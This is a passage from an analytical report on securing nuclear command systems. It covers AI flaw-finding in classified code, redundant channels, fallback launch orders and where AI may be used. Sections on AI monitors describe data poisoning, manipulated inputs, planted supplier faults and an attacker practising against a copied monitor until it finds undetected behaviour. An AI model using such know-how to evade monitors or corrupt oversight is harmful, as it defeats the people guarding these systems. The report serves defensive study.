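The owner can also make updates safer. Lin recommends running old and new components in parallel for a long period and checking the new outputs against the old. This is expensive, and it adds connections between the two systems. One-way gateways that send both sets of outputs to a separate machine would avoid most of the risk from those connections. Mills and colleagues describe DARPA tools for patching programs whose source code is lost and for assessing certification evidence automatically. If these tools work on nuclear components, they would speed up the slow repairs that put the owner at a disadvantage.

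### Searching classified code with AI

An owner that wants AI to find flaws in its code before a rival does should run the model inside the classified network, on machines with no outward connection. Sending the code to a company's servers would expose the secrets that protect it. The owner can use an open-weight model or persuade an AI company to provide a copy of a closed one. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that the security company AISLE claims to have found over 200 published flaws using a system that can run fully air-gapped, with widely available or open-source-derived models.

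The security company Netskope has tried a largely automated search for flaws in its own products. Its *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos Preview chose what to examine and had to demonstrate each flaw on a real system. A second copy of the model then checked each demonstration on clean machines. Netskope reports finding 17 previously unknown flaws in open-source code that it uses. Repeating a demonstration filters out false alarms, but a copy of the same model may well miss the same flaws, so the owner of a nuclear command system should also use a model from another developer.

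A model may find few flaws. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the maintainer of cURL reports that the model found just one vulnerability in cURL. Earlier searches over many years could have left little to find, or the model could have missed things. An owner can get some idea of which explanation is right by planting flaws and counting how many the model finds.

Repairs need stricter checks than findings. A sensible sequence would be:

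1. The model proposes a patch, and engineers confirm on an isolated copy that the original attack no longer works.
2. They replay a large set of recorded messages, to confirm that the component still accepts every genuine order and rejects every forged one.
3. If the component has a formal proof, the proof checker runs again on the changed code.
4. Two engineers who did not work on the patch approve it, and the new version runs alongside the old one before it takes over.

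The list of unrepaired flaws may be the most dangerous document in the process, because a thief who had it could skip most of the search for flaws. AI has also made it easier to turn such a list into working exploits. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 181 of 250 trials, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The tests left out some of the browser's defences, and nobody has independently repeated the tests.

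Few people should therefore see the results, and most of them should see only the results for the component they repair. If 180 open flaws are spread evenly over 12 separate lists, stealing one list reveals 15 of them. But an attack may combine flaws in several components, so a small group still has to see all the results, and its members and machines need the tightest controls.

If the list leaks, the owner has to assume the rival can use every flaw on it, and should isolate the worst-affected components at once. But the owner may never learn of a theft, so every flaw on the list should have a deadline for repairing it, cutting off access to it or formally accepting the risk.

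The owner can also keep the list short by searching one component at a time and dealing with the flaws found there before moving on. This leaves some flaws undiscovered for longer, which is a reasonable risk for an isolated component whose code no rival has, but not for one built from commercial software that anyone can search.

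## Separate channels and fallback orders

Repairs, proofs and inspections make a break-in less likely, but a state still has to plan for losing parts of its nuclear command system. The state can send orders over several channels that fail for different reasons, and tell its forces in advance what to do if every channel goes silent.

The US system has a "thick line" for peacetime and crises as well as the thin line that has to survive a nuclear attack, according to a brief from the think tank CSIS. Together, the two lines use five main kinds of channel.

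### What each channel can reach

| Channel | Reaches | Speed | What disables it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buried cable | Silos, fixed command posts, radio transmitters | Milliseconds | Cuts, explosions at either end, intruders in the switching equipment |
| Satellite | Almost any force with an antenna above water | About a quarter of a second | Jamming, anti-satellite weapons, nuclear explosions in space, loss of ground stations |
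| High-frequency radio | Aircraft, ships, trucks and bases thousands of kilometres away | Seconds for a short order | Jamming, solar storms, nuclear explosions at high altitude |
| Very-low-frequency radio | Submerged submarines, also bombers and silos | Seconds to minutes for a short order | Destruction of a few large transmitters |
| Airborne command post | Submarines, bombers and silos | Seconds to minutes once in the air | An attack before take-off, lack of fuel or runways |

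Cable carries the most data and is hard to jam, but it can't stay connected to anything that moves. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. These bunkers still need a cable or antenna that reaches the surface, and that link is much easier to destroy.

Communications satellites often sit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes a quarter of a second to go up and come back down. US nuclear forces use extremely high frequencies for this link because the narrow beams are hard to jam. A submarine must raise an antenna above the water to use it.

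High-frequency radio doesn't need satellites because its signals bounce between the ground and the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged air. Anything that disturbs the ionosphere can block them for hours. Solar disturbances can also look like an attack. Pimpale recounts that in 1967 a solar flare disabled American warning radars, and leaders briefly took it for Soviet jamming.

Seawater absorbs low frequencies more slowly than high ones, which is why submarines rely on very low frequencies. A signal falls to about 37% of its strength over a distance of roughly:

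distance in metres = 250 ÷ √(frequency in hertz)

That distance is 1.8 metres at 20,000 hertz, a very low frequency, and 8 centimetres at 10 million hertz, in the high-frequency band. Nine metres down, the very-low-frequency signal has a little under 1% of its strength left, which is enough for a sensitive receiver, but nothing remains of the high-frequency signal. However, such a low frequency carries very little data. At an assumed 50 bits per second, an order of 1,000 bits takes 20 seconds, and an ordinary photograph would take almost two days. The link also works in only one direction, so the sender can't tell whether the crew received the order.

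Land-based very-low-frequency transmitters are huge and easy to find, unlike the aircraft that do the same job. The US Navy's E-6B Mercury trails an antenna about five miles long, according to TWZ's *Navy's New Doomsday Plane Delayed* (2026). To reach missile silos, the aircraft uses line-of-sight radio. At 9,000 metres, the curve of the Earth blocks the signal beyond about 390 kilometres, so the aircraft has to fly fairly close to a missile field. The same curve hides it from distant surveillance radars, though Winter-Levy thinks AI might make such aircraft easier to target.

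*NC3* (2018), a set of slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, summarises an older study of what a Soviet attack could have done to these channels. The study counted 2,307 targets in the American command system, 143 of them top priority. The Soviet Union could have hit all of them with two warheads each, but not before the United States had time to launch missiles, get bombers into the air and alert its submarines. The study concluded that retaliation was certain, even if it came late, and that airborne command posts and relays were critical to every part of the force because the Soviets could not target them.

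That conclusion is weaker today. In 1990, the United States stopped keeping a command post in the air around the clock. The National Interest's *Would America Survive a Nuclear First Strike* (2024) reports that Don Bacon, a congressman and retired Air Force general, warned that an attack could reach the aircraft on the ground within eight minutes. The military would presumably send them up earlier in a crisis, so the danger is greatest in an attack without warning.

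### Replacing the aircraft and the satellites

The E-6B relays orders to submarines and also serves as an airborne command post that can launch Minuteman missiles. Its successor, the E-130J Phoenix II, will do only the first job, according to TWZ's *Navy Doomsday Plane Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js*. Another aircraft will have to take over the second, or the ageing E-6Bs will have to keep flying. Splitting the jobs between two types of aircraft could be an advantage, because a fault in one type would be less likely to ground both.

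The Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, ordered three development aircraft, with options for up to three test aircraft and up to six from the first production run. According to Shephard Media's *Northrop gets $3.5 billion contract to integrate mission systems for E-6B successor*, the first was originally due in 2026 and two more in 2027 and 2028. A Pentagon report in April 2026 still described the programme as "on track". By July, TWZ was reporting that the programme was delayed and that GAO had found its earlier concerns about development had come true. The aviation site MiGFlug, citing GAO, says the production decision has slipped by about a year.

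The Space Force is also replacing the satellites that carry nuclear orders. In July 2025 it chose Boeing to build the first replacement, with delivery planned for 2031. Some officials would go further and spread the job over many small satellites in low orbit. *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) cites General Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, on spreading nuclear command over 400 satellites, which would give an attacker far more to shoot down.

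The Atlantic Council says the Pentagon should not entrust nuclear command to such a network unless it can harden the network against nuclear attack at an acceptable cost. A nuclear explosion in space leaves radiation that can damage many low-orbiting satellites at once, as an American test did in 1962. Adding satellites helps against missiles that have to hit them one by one, but it doesn't protect against a cyberattack if all 400 run the same software and take instructions from the same ground stations. An intruder may then need only one flaw to compromise the whole network.

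### Why a fifth channel barely helps

Nobody outside the US government can say how reliable these channels are together. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines the military's rules for testing its nuclear systems. It finds that the overall probability of positive control, the "always" half of the requirement, is unknown and that the performance data are secret. The following figures are therefore invented.

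Suppose there are n channels and each has a chance p of failing in an attack, independently of the others. Suppose there is also a chance c of a common-cause failure, meaning one fault or attack that disables all of them together. Then:

chance of losing every channel = c + (1 − c) × p^n

| Arrangement, with each channel 20% likely to fail unless stated | Chance of losing every channel |
|---|---|
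| Four channels, no common cause | 0.16% |
| Four channels, 5% common-cause risk | 5.2% |
| Five channels, 5% common-cause risk | 5.0% |
| Four channels, each only 10% likely to fail, 5% common-cause risk | 5.0% |
| Four channels, 2.5% common-cause risk | 2.7% |
| Four channels, 5% common-cause risk that spares one of them | 1.2% |

The common-cause risk accounts for nearly all of the 5.2%. Adding a fifth channel lowers the total by only about a tenth of a percentage point, as does halving the failure rate of every channel. Halving the common-cause risk cuts the total by about half. Keeping one channel independent of the common cause lowers it even further, because that channel still has an 80% chance of working when the common cause disables the other three.

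Common causes are easy to overlook because they often lie outside the channels. *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (Bracken, 2020) describes a Cold War worry that different parts of the command system depended on the same telephone network and power grid. Modern channels may also share encryption equipment, time signals or a maintenance contractor. In the 1979 false alarm, the common cause was one computer that fed several command posts.

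### What AI does to shared software

An attacker with missiles has to destroy a cable, a satellite and an aircraft separately, with a different weapon for each. But if all three channels use the same program to read incoming messages, an attacker may be able to disable them all through one flaw in it. Widely used programs are also the easiest for an attacker to obtain and search for flaws in private. Project Glasswing showed how many flaws AI can find in widely used software, and how slowly people repair them.

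Suppose an attacker needs an exploit for each of four channels and has a 30% chance of finding one in any given program. The attacker has a 0.8% chance of finding all four exploits if the channels run unrelated programs, but a 30% chance if they all run the same one. The table shows how these chances change as AI improves the attacker's odds with each program.

| Chance of finding an exploit in one program | Four unrelated programs | One shared program |
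|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 30% |
| 60% | 13% | 60% |
| 90% | 66% | 90% |

Shared software is always worse for the defender than unrelated programs, but the difference shrinks as AI gets better, because an attacker that can break almost any program can break four different ones. The attacker's searches for flaws may also not be independent, if it uses the same model for all of them and that model is good at finding a type of mistake that all four programs contain.

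Using different software on each channel helps, but it isn't enough over a service life of decades. At least one channel should need as little software as possible between the person giving the order and the crew receiving it. An attacker with an exploit still needs access to the system, and a simple receiver with no connection to anything else is hard to reach and hard to break.

### Programs that failed together

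In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope of avoiding shared flaws. The method dates from 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The versions run side by side and vote, so with three versions, two correct ones outvote a faulty one. The method works as well as its supporters hope only if the versions fail independently.

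*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from a single specification. The program addressed a simple missile-defence problem by reading simulated radar data and deciding whether to launch an interceptor. Each version ran on a million test cases.

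Most versions were very reliable, but in 1,255 of the cases at least two failed together, and in the worst cases eight did. This was far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence.

The likely reason is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. People who have never met can misread the same sentence in a specification or forget the same unusual case. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced the failures to their causes in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) and concluded that small changes in how the teams worked, such as using different programming languages, would probably not have helped much.

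Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had done. The experiment covered one small program, so its failure rates don't carry over to a satellite terminal or a radio. It undermines the practice of multiplying failure rates together, which produced the 0.16% figure for four channels, but it doesn't prove that separate versions are useless.

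An owner can't easily show by testing that its channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical amount of testing can establish independence where the required reliability is extremely high. Even for a modest target of 0.16%, an owner would need about 1,900 realistic exercises in a row without a total loss to be 95% confident that four channels fail together less often than that. At one exercise a week, this would take 36 years. Exercises also can't reveal an intruder who is waiting for a real war to act.

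AI has made it much cheaper to write separate versions of a program. The Shape of Code notes that people have started experimenting with language models that write many versions. It is doubtful that such versions fail independently. If people trained at different universities make the same mistakes, copies of one model, trained on the same data, will probably share even more. Versions from different developers' models may do better, but an owner would still have to search each one for flaws, certify it, and repair it for decades.

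Nuclear command channels are more convincingly separate when they rely on different physics than when they run different code. A solar storm that knocks out high-frequency radio leaves buried cable working. The system's owner can verify this separation by tracing each channel from end to end and listing everything it depends on, including power supplies and the keys that authenticate orders.

### Orders for when contact is lost

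If every channel fails, the forces can act only on instructions they already have. These fallback orders also affect decisions made while the channels still work. A president deciding under apparent attack risks failing to respond to a real attack or responding to a false one (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). A president who knows that the forces can retaliate even if Washington is destroyed has less reason to decide within minutes.

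Fallback orders suit forces that survive by hiding, but they are of little use for missiles in silos. Pimpale estimates that passing authority to a backup probably takes longer than 30 minutes, by which time the silos would be under attack.

Britain's fallback orders are the best known. The prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" that each missile submarine carries. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the commander follows set procedures to judge whether a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and opens the letter only after concluding that it has. The letter may contain an instruction to launch.

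The letters are publicly known to exist, but their contents are secret, and the government hasn't published the checks that come before opening them. A popular story that the crew listens for BBC Radio 4 may be true, but it is better treated as conjecture. The arrangement implies that the crew can fire without receiving a code from ashore, so the "never" half of the requirement depends on the people aboard and how well they can tell whether the country has been destroyed or their radio has failed.

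Accounts differ on how Russia's system, Perimeter, works. Winter-Levy described it to 80,000 Hours as a Cold War system designed to launch automatically if it determined that an attack had wiped out the leadership. Pimpale says it only passed launch authority to people in a bunker, who would make the decision. He relies on an interview with Danilevich, a retired Soviet general, who said planners briefly considered full automation but thought the risk of accidental war too great.

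The second account is more convincing because it comes from someone who was there, though both reach the public second-hand. Perimeter does exist, and the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that it was still on duty. There is only conjecture about how much of it now runs without people and which signals would activate it.

The best-documented U.S. arrangement dates from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency. Papers published by the National Security Archive show that he gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026) also points to such "predelegation" around 1960.

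The US government's current public position is that only the president can order a nuclear launch. If the president dies, the office passes to the next person in the legal line of succession. This is different from authorising a general in advance to order a launch. People outside the government don't know whether any such advance authority still exists. The E-6B's ability to launch Minuteman missiles doesn't show that it does, because the crew may be able to transmit an order without having the authority to give one.

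War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* proposes a new American system in which the president would choose responses to a comprehensive set of scenarios in advance, in calm conditions. AI would help interpret the sensor data but would not choose the responses. The system would still have to recognise which scenario was under way, so an intruder who falsified its data could trigger the wrong response without altering the president's choices.

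It might also retaliate against the wrong country. Matteucci's study for the Institute for Defense Analyses advises commanders to assume that nobody can immediately identify who is behind a cyberattack or other attack without explosives. An order written in advance can't name the attacker, and a submarine crew with no contact may have no way to learn who it was.

### When silence is a false alarm

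A fallback order needs a trigger, and silence alone is a very bad one. Suppose ordinary faults cut off a crew completely once a year, and a nuclear attack does so once in 1,000 years. An attack would then cause only about one in 1,000 of the silences the crew experiences.

Suppose the crew must also observe two other signs, such as a sensor report of nuclear explosions and the disappearance of civilian radio stations. Each sign appears falsely in 1% of accidental outages. Both appear falsely in one outage in 10,000, or 0.1 times in 1,000 years. When the crew observes silence and both signs, the chance of a real attack is 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%.

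If an intruder can fake one of the signs in every outage, only the other sign still protects against error. That sign appears falsely in ten of the 1,000 outages, so the chance of a real attack when both signs appear falls to 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

| Condition for acting | False triggers in 1,000 years | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Silence alone | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Silence and two signs | 0.1 | 91% |
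| The same, with one sign faked in every outage | 10 | 9% |
| The same, and silence lasting more than a day | 0.1 | 91% |

The last row assumes that only 1% of accidental outages last more than a day. Waiting then fully offsets the effect of the faked sign, unless the intruder can also prolong the outages.

These results assume that every real attack cuts contact and produces both signs, and that false signs occur independently of each other. If both signs come through the same computer and always go wrong together, the figure is 9% even without an intruder, so common-cause failure is as damaging for the signs as it is for the channels. The rate of attacks is a guess, and no one has the data to improve it much.

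Even 91% is low for a decision to use nuclear weapons, because one trigger in 11 would start a nuclear war by mistake. A third independent sign would help, but each extra condition makes it more likely that a genuine order never takes effect. If each of two signs fails to reach the crew in 10% of real attacks, the fallback order takes effect in only 81% of them.

A crisis makes a nuclear attack more likely, which makes silence more alarming, but it also makes other causes of silence more likely. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) examines how strikes on dual-use command systems in a conventional war could degrade nuclear command even if the attacker did not intend to start a nuclear war. A submarine crew might then lose contact and hear accurate reports of explosions even though nobody had used a nuclear weapon.

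The signs should therefore be specific to nuclear explosions, come from equipment that shares nothing with the failed channels, and be hard to fake from a distance. A civilian radio station going off the air is neither specific to nuclear explosions nor hard to fake, though it may be independent of the failed channels. The order should also require the crew to keep trying every channel while it waits, and a genuine message from the leadership should cancel it at any point before launch. A submarine at sea can wait a day or longer under these rules, but missiles in silos can't, so crews following a fallback order for them would have to act on much weaker evidence or act too late.

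## Where to allow AI inside nuclear command

An AI model that searches code for flaws finishes its work before the code goes into service. A model that helps run the command system stays inside it, where attackers can try to deceive or corrupt it in three main ways:

- **Data poisoning:** the attacker alters the data a model learns from, so that it learns something false.
- **Manipulated inputs:** the attacker leaves the model alone and feeds it data designed to produce a wrong answer.
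- **A compromised supplier:** the model arrives with a hidden fault, because the supplier planted it or somebody broke into the supplier.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that these weaknesses are of a familiar kind but matter more once commanders depend on the AI. They are also harder to find, because an engineer can read an ordinary program line by line, but nobody can yet reliably find a fault planted among a model's billions of numbers.

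An owner should therefore decide separately for each function. The verdicts in this table are judgements based on public descriptions.

| Function | Gain | New way in | With the AI off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitoring | Finds intruders within minutes | Model learns to treat an intruder's traffic as normal | Orders still get through, detection slows | Allow, with read-only access |
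| Sensor fusion | Fewer false alarms | Signals shaped to look like missiles, or to look harmless | Works if staff can still read each sensor | Run beside the existing system |
| Maintenance | Replaces parts before they fail | Falsified repair records | Staff return to fixed schedules | Allow |
| Planning | Revises strike plans faster | Corrupted data on targets or forces | Works more slowly | Allow drafts that people can check |
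| Advice to leaders | Summaries and options within minutes | Fake reports and recordings, or a slanted model | Advisers brief leaders as they do now | Delay |
| Authority to launch | Retaliation even if the leaders are dead | Any false signal that meets the launch conditions | Automatic retaliation stops | Prohibit |

AI is easier to allow in maintenance and planning because most of that work happens in peacetime, when people have days to check it. Staff would not have that time if they used AI to rewrite a strike plan during a crisis.

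### An AI monitor on a command network

An AI monitor learns what normal traffic looks like on a command network that produces, say, a million log-ins, messages and other events a day, and flags anything unusual. In some of the AI-assisted intrusions that the FBI examined, attackers gained high-level access in under three hours. Staff who review the logs once a day would usually catch such an intrusion too late, but an alarm within five minutes would give them a chance to respond.

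Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor checks one million events a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000. Reviewing the ten false alarms at 30 minutes each would take five hours of staff time a day, which is manageable. In a crisis, traffic might grow tenfold, and much of it would look unusual because forces would be dispersing and commanders would be using backup channels. If the error rate also rose tenfold, there would be 1,000 false alarms a day, requiring 500 hours of work. Staff would have to ignore most of them or let the monitor act on its own. Training the monitor on data from large exercises would help, but no exercise fully resembles a war.

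Letting the monitor act on its own is dangerous on a channel that carries launch orders. An attacker who can't jam the channel might be able to make the monitor cut it off. On such channels the monitor should only alert people. On an office network it can disconnect a suspicious machine, because a mistake there does much less harm.

The monitor also has to receive records from nearly every machine. An intruder who took it over would get a map of the network and, if the monitor can issue commands, a way to control the network. One-way gateways can limit this risk by sending copies of the records to the monitor and letting nothing back into the network. The alerts then appear on a separate screen. The monitor can't respond automatically with this setup, but the owner doesn't want it to on these channels.

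An intruder can poison a monitor simply by being active on the network while the monitor is being trained, because the monitor will then treat the intruder's traffic as normal. The owner can reduce this risk by training the monitor on a network freshly rebuilt from trusted software. Keeping the previous version of the monitor also helps, because engineers can investigate anything that the old version flags and the new one doesn't.

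Using the same model on every network creates a risk of common-cause failure. Suppose each monitor has a 10% chance of missing a particular intrusion, and an attacker has to get into four networks unnoticed. The attacker's chance of going unnoticed is 0.01% if the monitors fail independently, but 10% if they all run the same model and miss the same things. An attacker with a copy of the model can raise that chance further by practising in private until they find behaviour the model doesn't flag.

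A drawback of open-weight models is that rivals can download them too. Further training on the owner's secret data makes the rival's copy a less accurate guide to the owner's model. The owner can also use models from different developers and keep some simple fixed rules, such as raising an alarm whenever two machines communicate for the first time, which an intruder can't poison because they don't learn from data.

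A supplier can also become unavailable without any attack. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that Anthropic objected in 2026 to the use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The government moved to end some of its contracts, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. An owner therefore needs a local copy of any model it relies on, the legal right to keep using it, and a tested replacement.

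Monitoring for intruders is a sensible first use of AI in nuclear command, because launch orders still get through if the monitor fails completely. It does depend on enough staff continuing to practise finding intruders without AI.

### Why a human decision at the end is not enough

A president deciding whether to launch sees the result of many earlier judgements about what the sensors detected and what it means. If an attacker has corrupted one of those judgements, the president may reason well and still make the wrong decision.

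This could happen in sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture. Suppose infrared satellites and radars each have a one in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting an attack on a given day. If their errors are independent, both will report a false attack on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose one AI model processes both streams of data and mistakes harmless signals for an attack once in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. Leaders would then see a false attack that often, with both kinds of sensor appearing to agree. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate how a shared model can undo the protection of having sensors that rely on different physics.

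In 1979, staff identified the training-tape alarm as false by checking with radar sites whose data had not passed through the faulty computer. If one AI model had interpreted the data both at the radar sites and at the warning center, the check might have repeated the mistake. A person at the end of the process provides protection only if they have enough time and some evidence that the AI has not processed.

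AI could still greatly improve early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. A reliable version might have prevented the false alarm of October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling object for a missile. But an attacker who learned how the software works could try to disguise a missile as an object it would discard. The software might also miss a new type of missile that doesn't match the records of past launches. It should therefore rank tracks for staff to examine and never delete them.

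Agahi also suggests using AI to recognise faulty sensors. That would have done little about the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which did not start in the sensors.

People tend to trust machines too much, especially under stress, a habit known as automation bias. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, adds that leaders may not know AI has influenced what they see. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, and the summary might shape a nuclear assessment several steps later. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also warns that rivals could fake recordings of leaders or use language models to manipulate the signs of an attack that analysts look for.

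During the conventional war in Iran in 2026, US forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, and their commander said that people remained responsible for decisions to use force. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites it as an example of the danger of acting on intelligence that nobody has adequately verified. Whatever part AI played in the strike, human responsibility for the final decision did not prevent it.

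### Authority to launch

Supporters of automatic retaliation want to convince a rival that killing the leadership would not prevent a response. Automation could also make aggressive threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with a nuclear strike if they intervene. Participants found the threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out, and they were more willing to back down.

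Answers to an imaginary crisis are weak evidence of what a government would do, but the experiment shows why a state might be tempted to automate a nuclear threat and why that would be hard to do safely. An automated threat is more convincing than a human one because people have less chance to stop it. Any safeguard that lets people stop it therefore weakens the threat. A state with submarines that can survive an attack gains little from automation and would take on a new risk of launching by mistake.

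### What governments have promised

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House readout. The statement doesn't define human control, and it covers only the decision, so AI could still interpret warnings, draft plans, advise leaders and route messages. It is not a treaty and has no means of verification.

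Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that getting the same sentence into both countries' readouts was a win, but added, "I wouldn't call it an agreement."

The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a "human in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." about starting or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to at least some of the work that comes before the decision. But a later administration can replace this policy. Shanahan notes that similar wording appeared in a draft of an American declaration on military AI but not in the final version, which does not mention nuclear weapons.

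Congress wrote a policy into law in December 2024, in Section 1638 of the annual defence act. Under it, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section names three things to protect:

- the functioning of weapons systems
- "the validation of communications from command authorities"
- "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

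The FY2025 NDAA's section on AI in nuclear weapons uses the word "should" and sets no penalty, inspection or technical standard. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, overstates the law's effect by claiming in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures human control. The policy does cover more than the launch decision, since an AI that weakened the authentication of orders would go against it even if a person gave every order.

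Several bills introduced in 2026 would be stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to authorise a nuclear launch. Senator Adam Schiff's would write into law an existing Pentagon policy of keeping people involved in decisions on nuclear use. Neither bill would by itself prevent corrupted information from reaching the president.

### What is actually in use

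Strategic Command's leaders have said much more about wanting AI than about what they have installed. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command until December 2025, said AI had a role in protecting nuclear command systems, according to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems*. He wanted a human to stay in the loop.

His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told senators in 2025 that he would "explore all possible technologies" to keep the system reliable. His written answers, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, also state that the Defense Cyber Defense Center provides the system's cyber defences, including "sensing and monitoring". Neither answer mentions AI, so they don't show whether the centre uses it for this work.

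The best public sign of use comes from Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI. They told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as intelligence analysis and office work. They cited AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command as an example of continuing progress, but did not name a system or say how widely the military uses AI for this purpose.

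Other evidence concerns plans and development. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other data to identify threats. In March 2026 Strategic Command invited companies and universities to join an alliance on nuclear command technology, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracting records and commanders' statements that AI is entering systems meant to predict launches. Systems the military is buying may still be years away from use.

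Experts also seem to disagree about past use of AI in nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command system. Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, says in *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems* that the United States has used AI in its system before. They may mean different things by AI, since some definitions include older programs that sort sensor data.

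### Adopt now or wait

Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear weapons, told ChinaTalk that keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether would be "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve warning and detection. He would exclude it only from the decision to use the weapons. Correll said in August 2026 that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. A simpler argument applies to network defence, where attackers already use AI and people working without it may be too slow to stop them.

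The case for delay is that little of AI's effect on nuclear command can be tested. Shanahan says no current simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis, and that errors could spread between connected models in ways nobody predicted. Reiner warns that new AI tools give attackers more targets and make the system less transparent. Excluding AI from the nuclear system itself would not remove these risks, because non-nuclear command systems can feed information into nuclear decisions. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, lists AI among the trends that make those non-nuclear systems more complex and vulnerable.

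Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different functions. Delaying the use of AI is risky in network monitoring, where an attacker's AI may already work faster than the defender's staff, and a read-only monitor can do only limited harm. Delay does much less harm in advising leaders, because human advisers can already do that job, and a subtle AI error there could be catastrophic. Sensor fusion falls in between. The owner can run an AI fusion system for years alongside the existing warning system, keep its output away from the duty crew, and count its false alarms and missed attacks.

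## Testing whether the hardening works

Designers tend to test a protection against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. An outside evaluator with clearance to see the design can look for the attacks they missed. A red team needs a map of the system's links and a definition of failure before it starts, because it won't attack a link that isn't on the map and can't report a failure that nobody has defined.

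### Following one order

The evaluator starts with one essential function, such as getting a launch order from the president to a submarine, and lists every machine, cable, radio link, key, power supply, supplier and person it depends on. The staff's diagram is a starting point, but a better check is to send a test message and ask staff to account for every machine that handled it. If the logs include a machine that isn't on the diagram, the diagram probably has other mistakes too. Matteucci recommends appointing a chief engineer for the whole American system, so that somebody is responsible for how the parts work together.

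The next step is to define failure in numbers before the test, because people can usually explain away a bad result afterwards. The submarine link might count as failing if a genuine order takes more than 15 minutes to arrive, or if the crew accepts a single forged one. Matteucci also wants the government to decide in secret how much risk to the system it will tolerate.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch, borrowing from the regulation of civil nuclear power. This would have to be paired with a requirement that valid orders get through, since a system that never delivered any order would meet the limit. Tests alone couldn't confirm a strict limit, because showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million per year would take about three million years without an accidental launch. The limit is still useful for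 comparing designs.

Component tests come next because they are cheap and testers can risk breaking things. Testers should examine each component as delivered, with the settings it will have in service, and feed it malformed messages, expired keys and wrong times. The links between components need their own tests, because a system can fail even when every component passes. In the false alarms of June 1980, the sensors worked, and the fault was in a computer that relayed messages. A system of 250 components has 31,125 possible pairs, and the evaluator needs the map to know which of them exchange data.

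### Red teams

The rules a red team works under largely decide what its results are worth. A team that starts outside the network and has two weeks mostly tests the outer defences. Matteucci advises planning on the assumption that attackers will get in. That is a good reason to start some attacks from the inside, with a stolen password or a corrupted part, and to measure how far the team gets before staff notice. (The HACMS researchers did this when they gave their red team control of one compartment of the helicopter's computer.)

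Matteucci would give nuclear command its own red teams and keep their members in the job long enough to build expertise. A permanent team may settle into familiar methods, though, so the owner should sometimes bring in outsiders as well.

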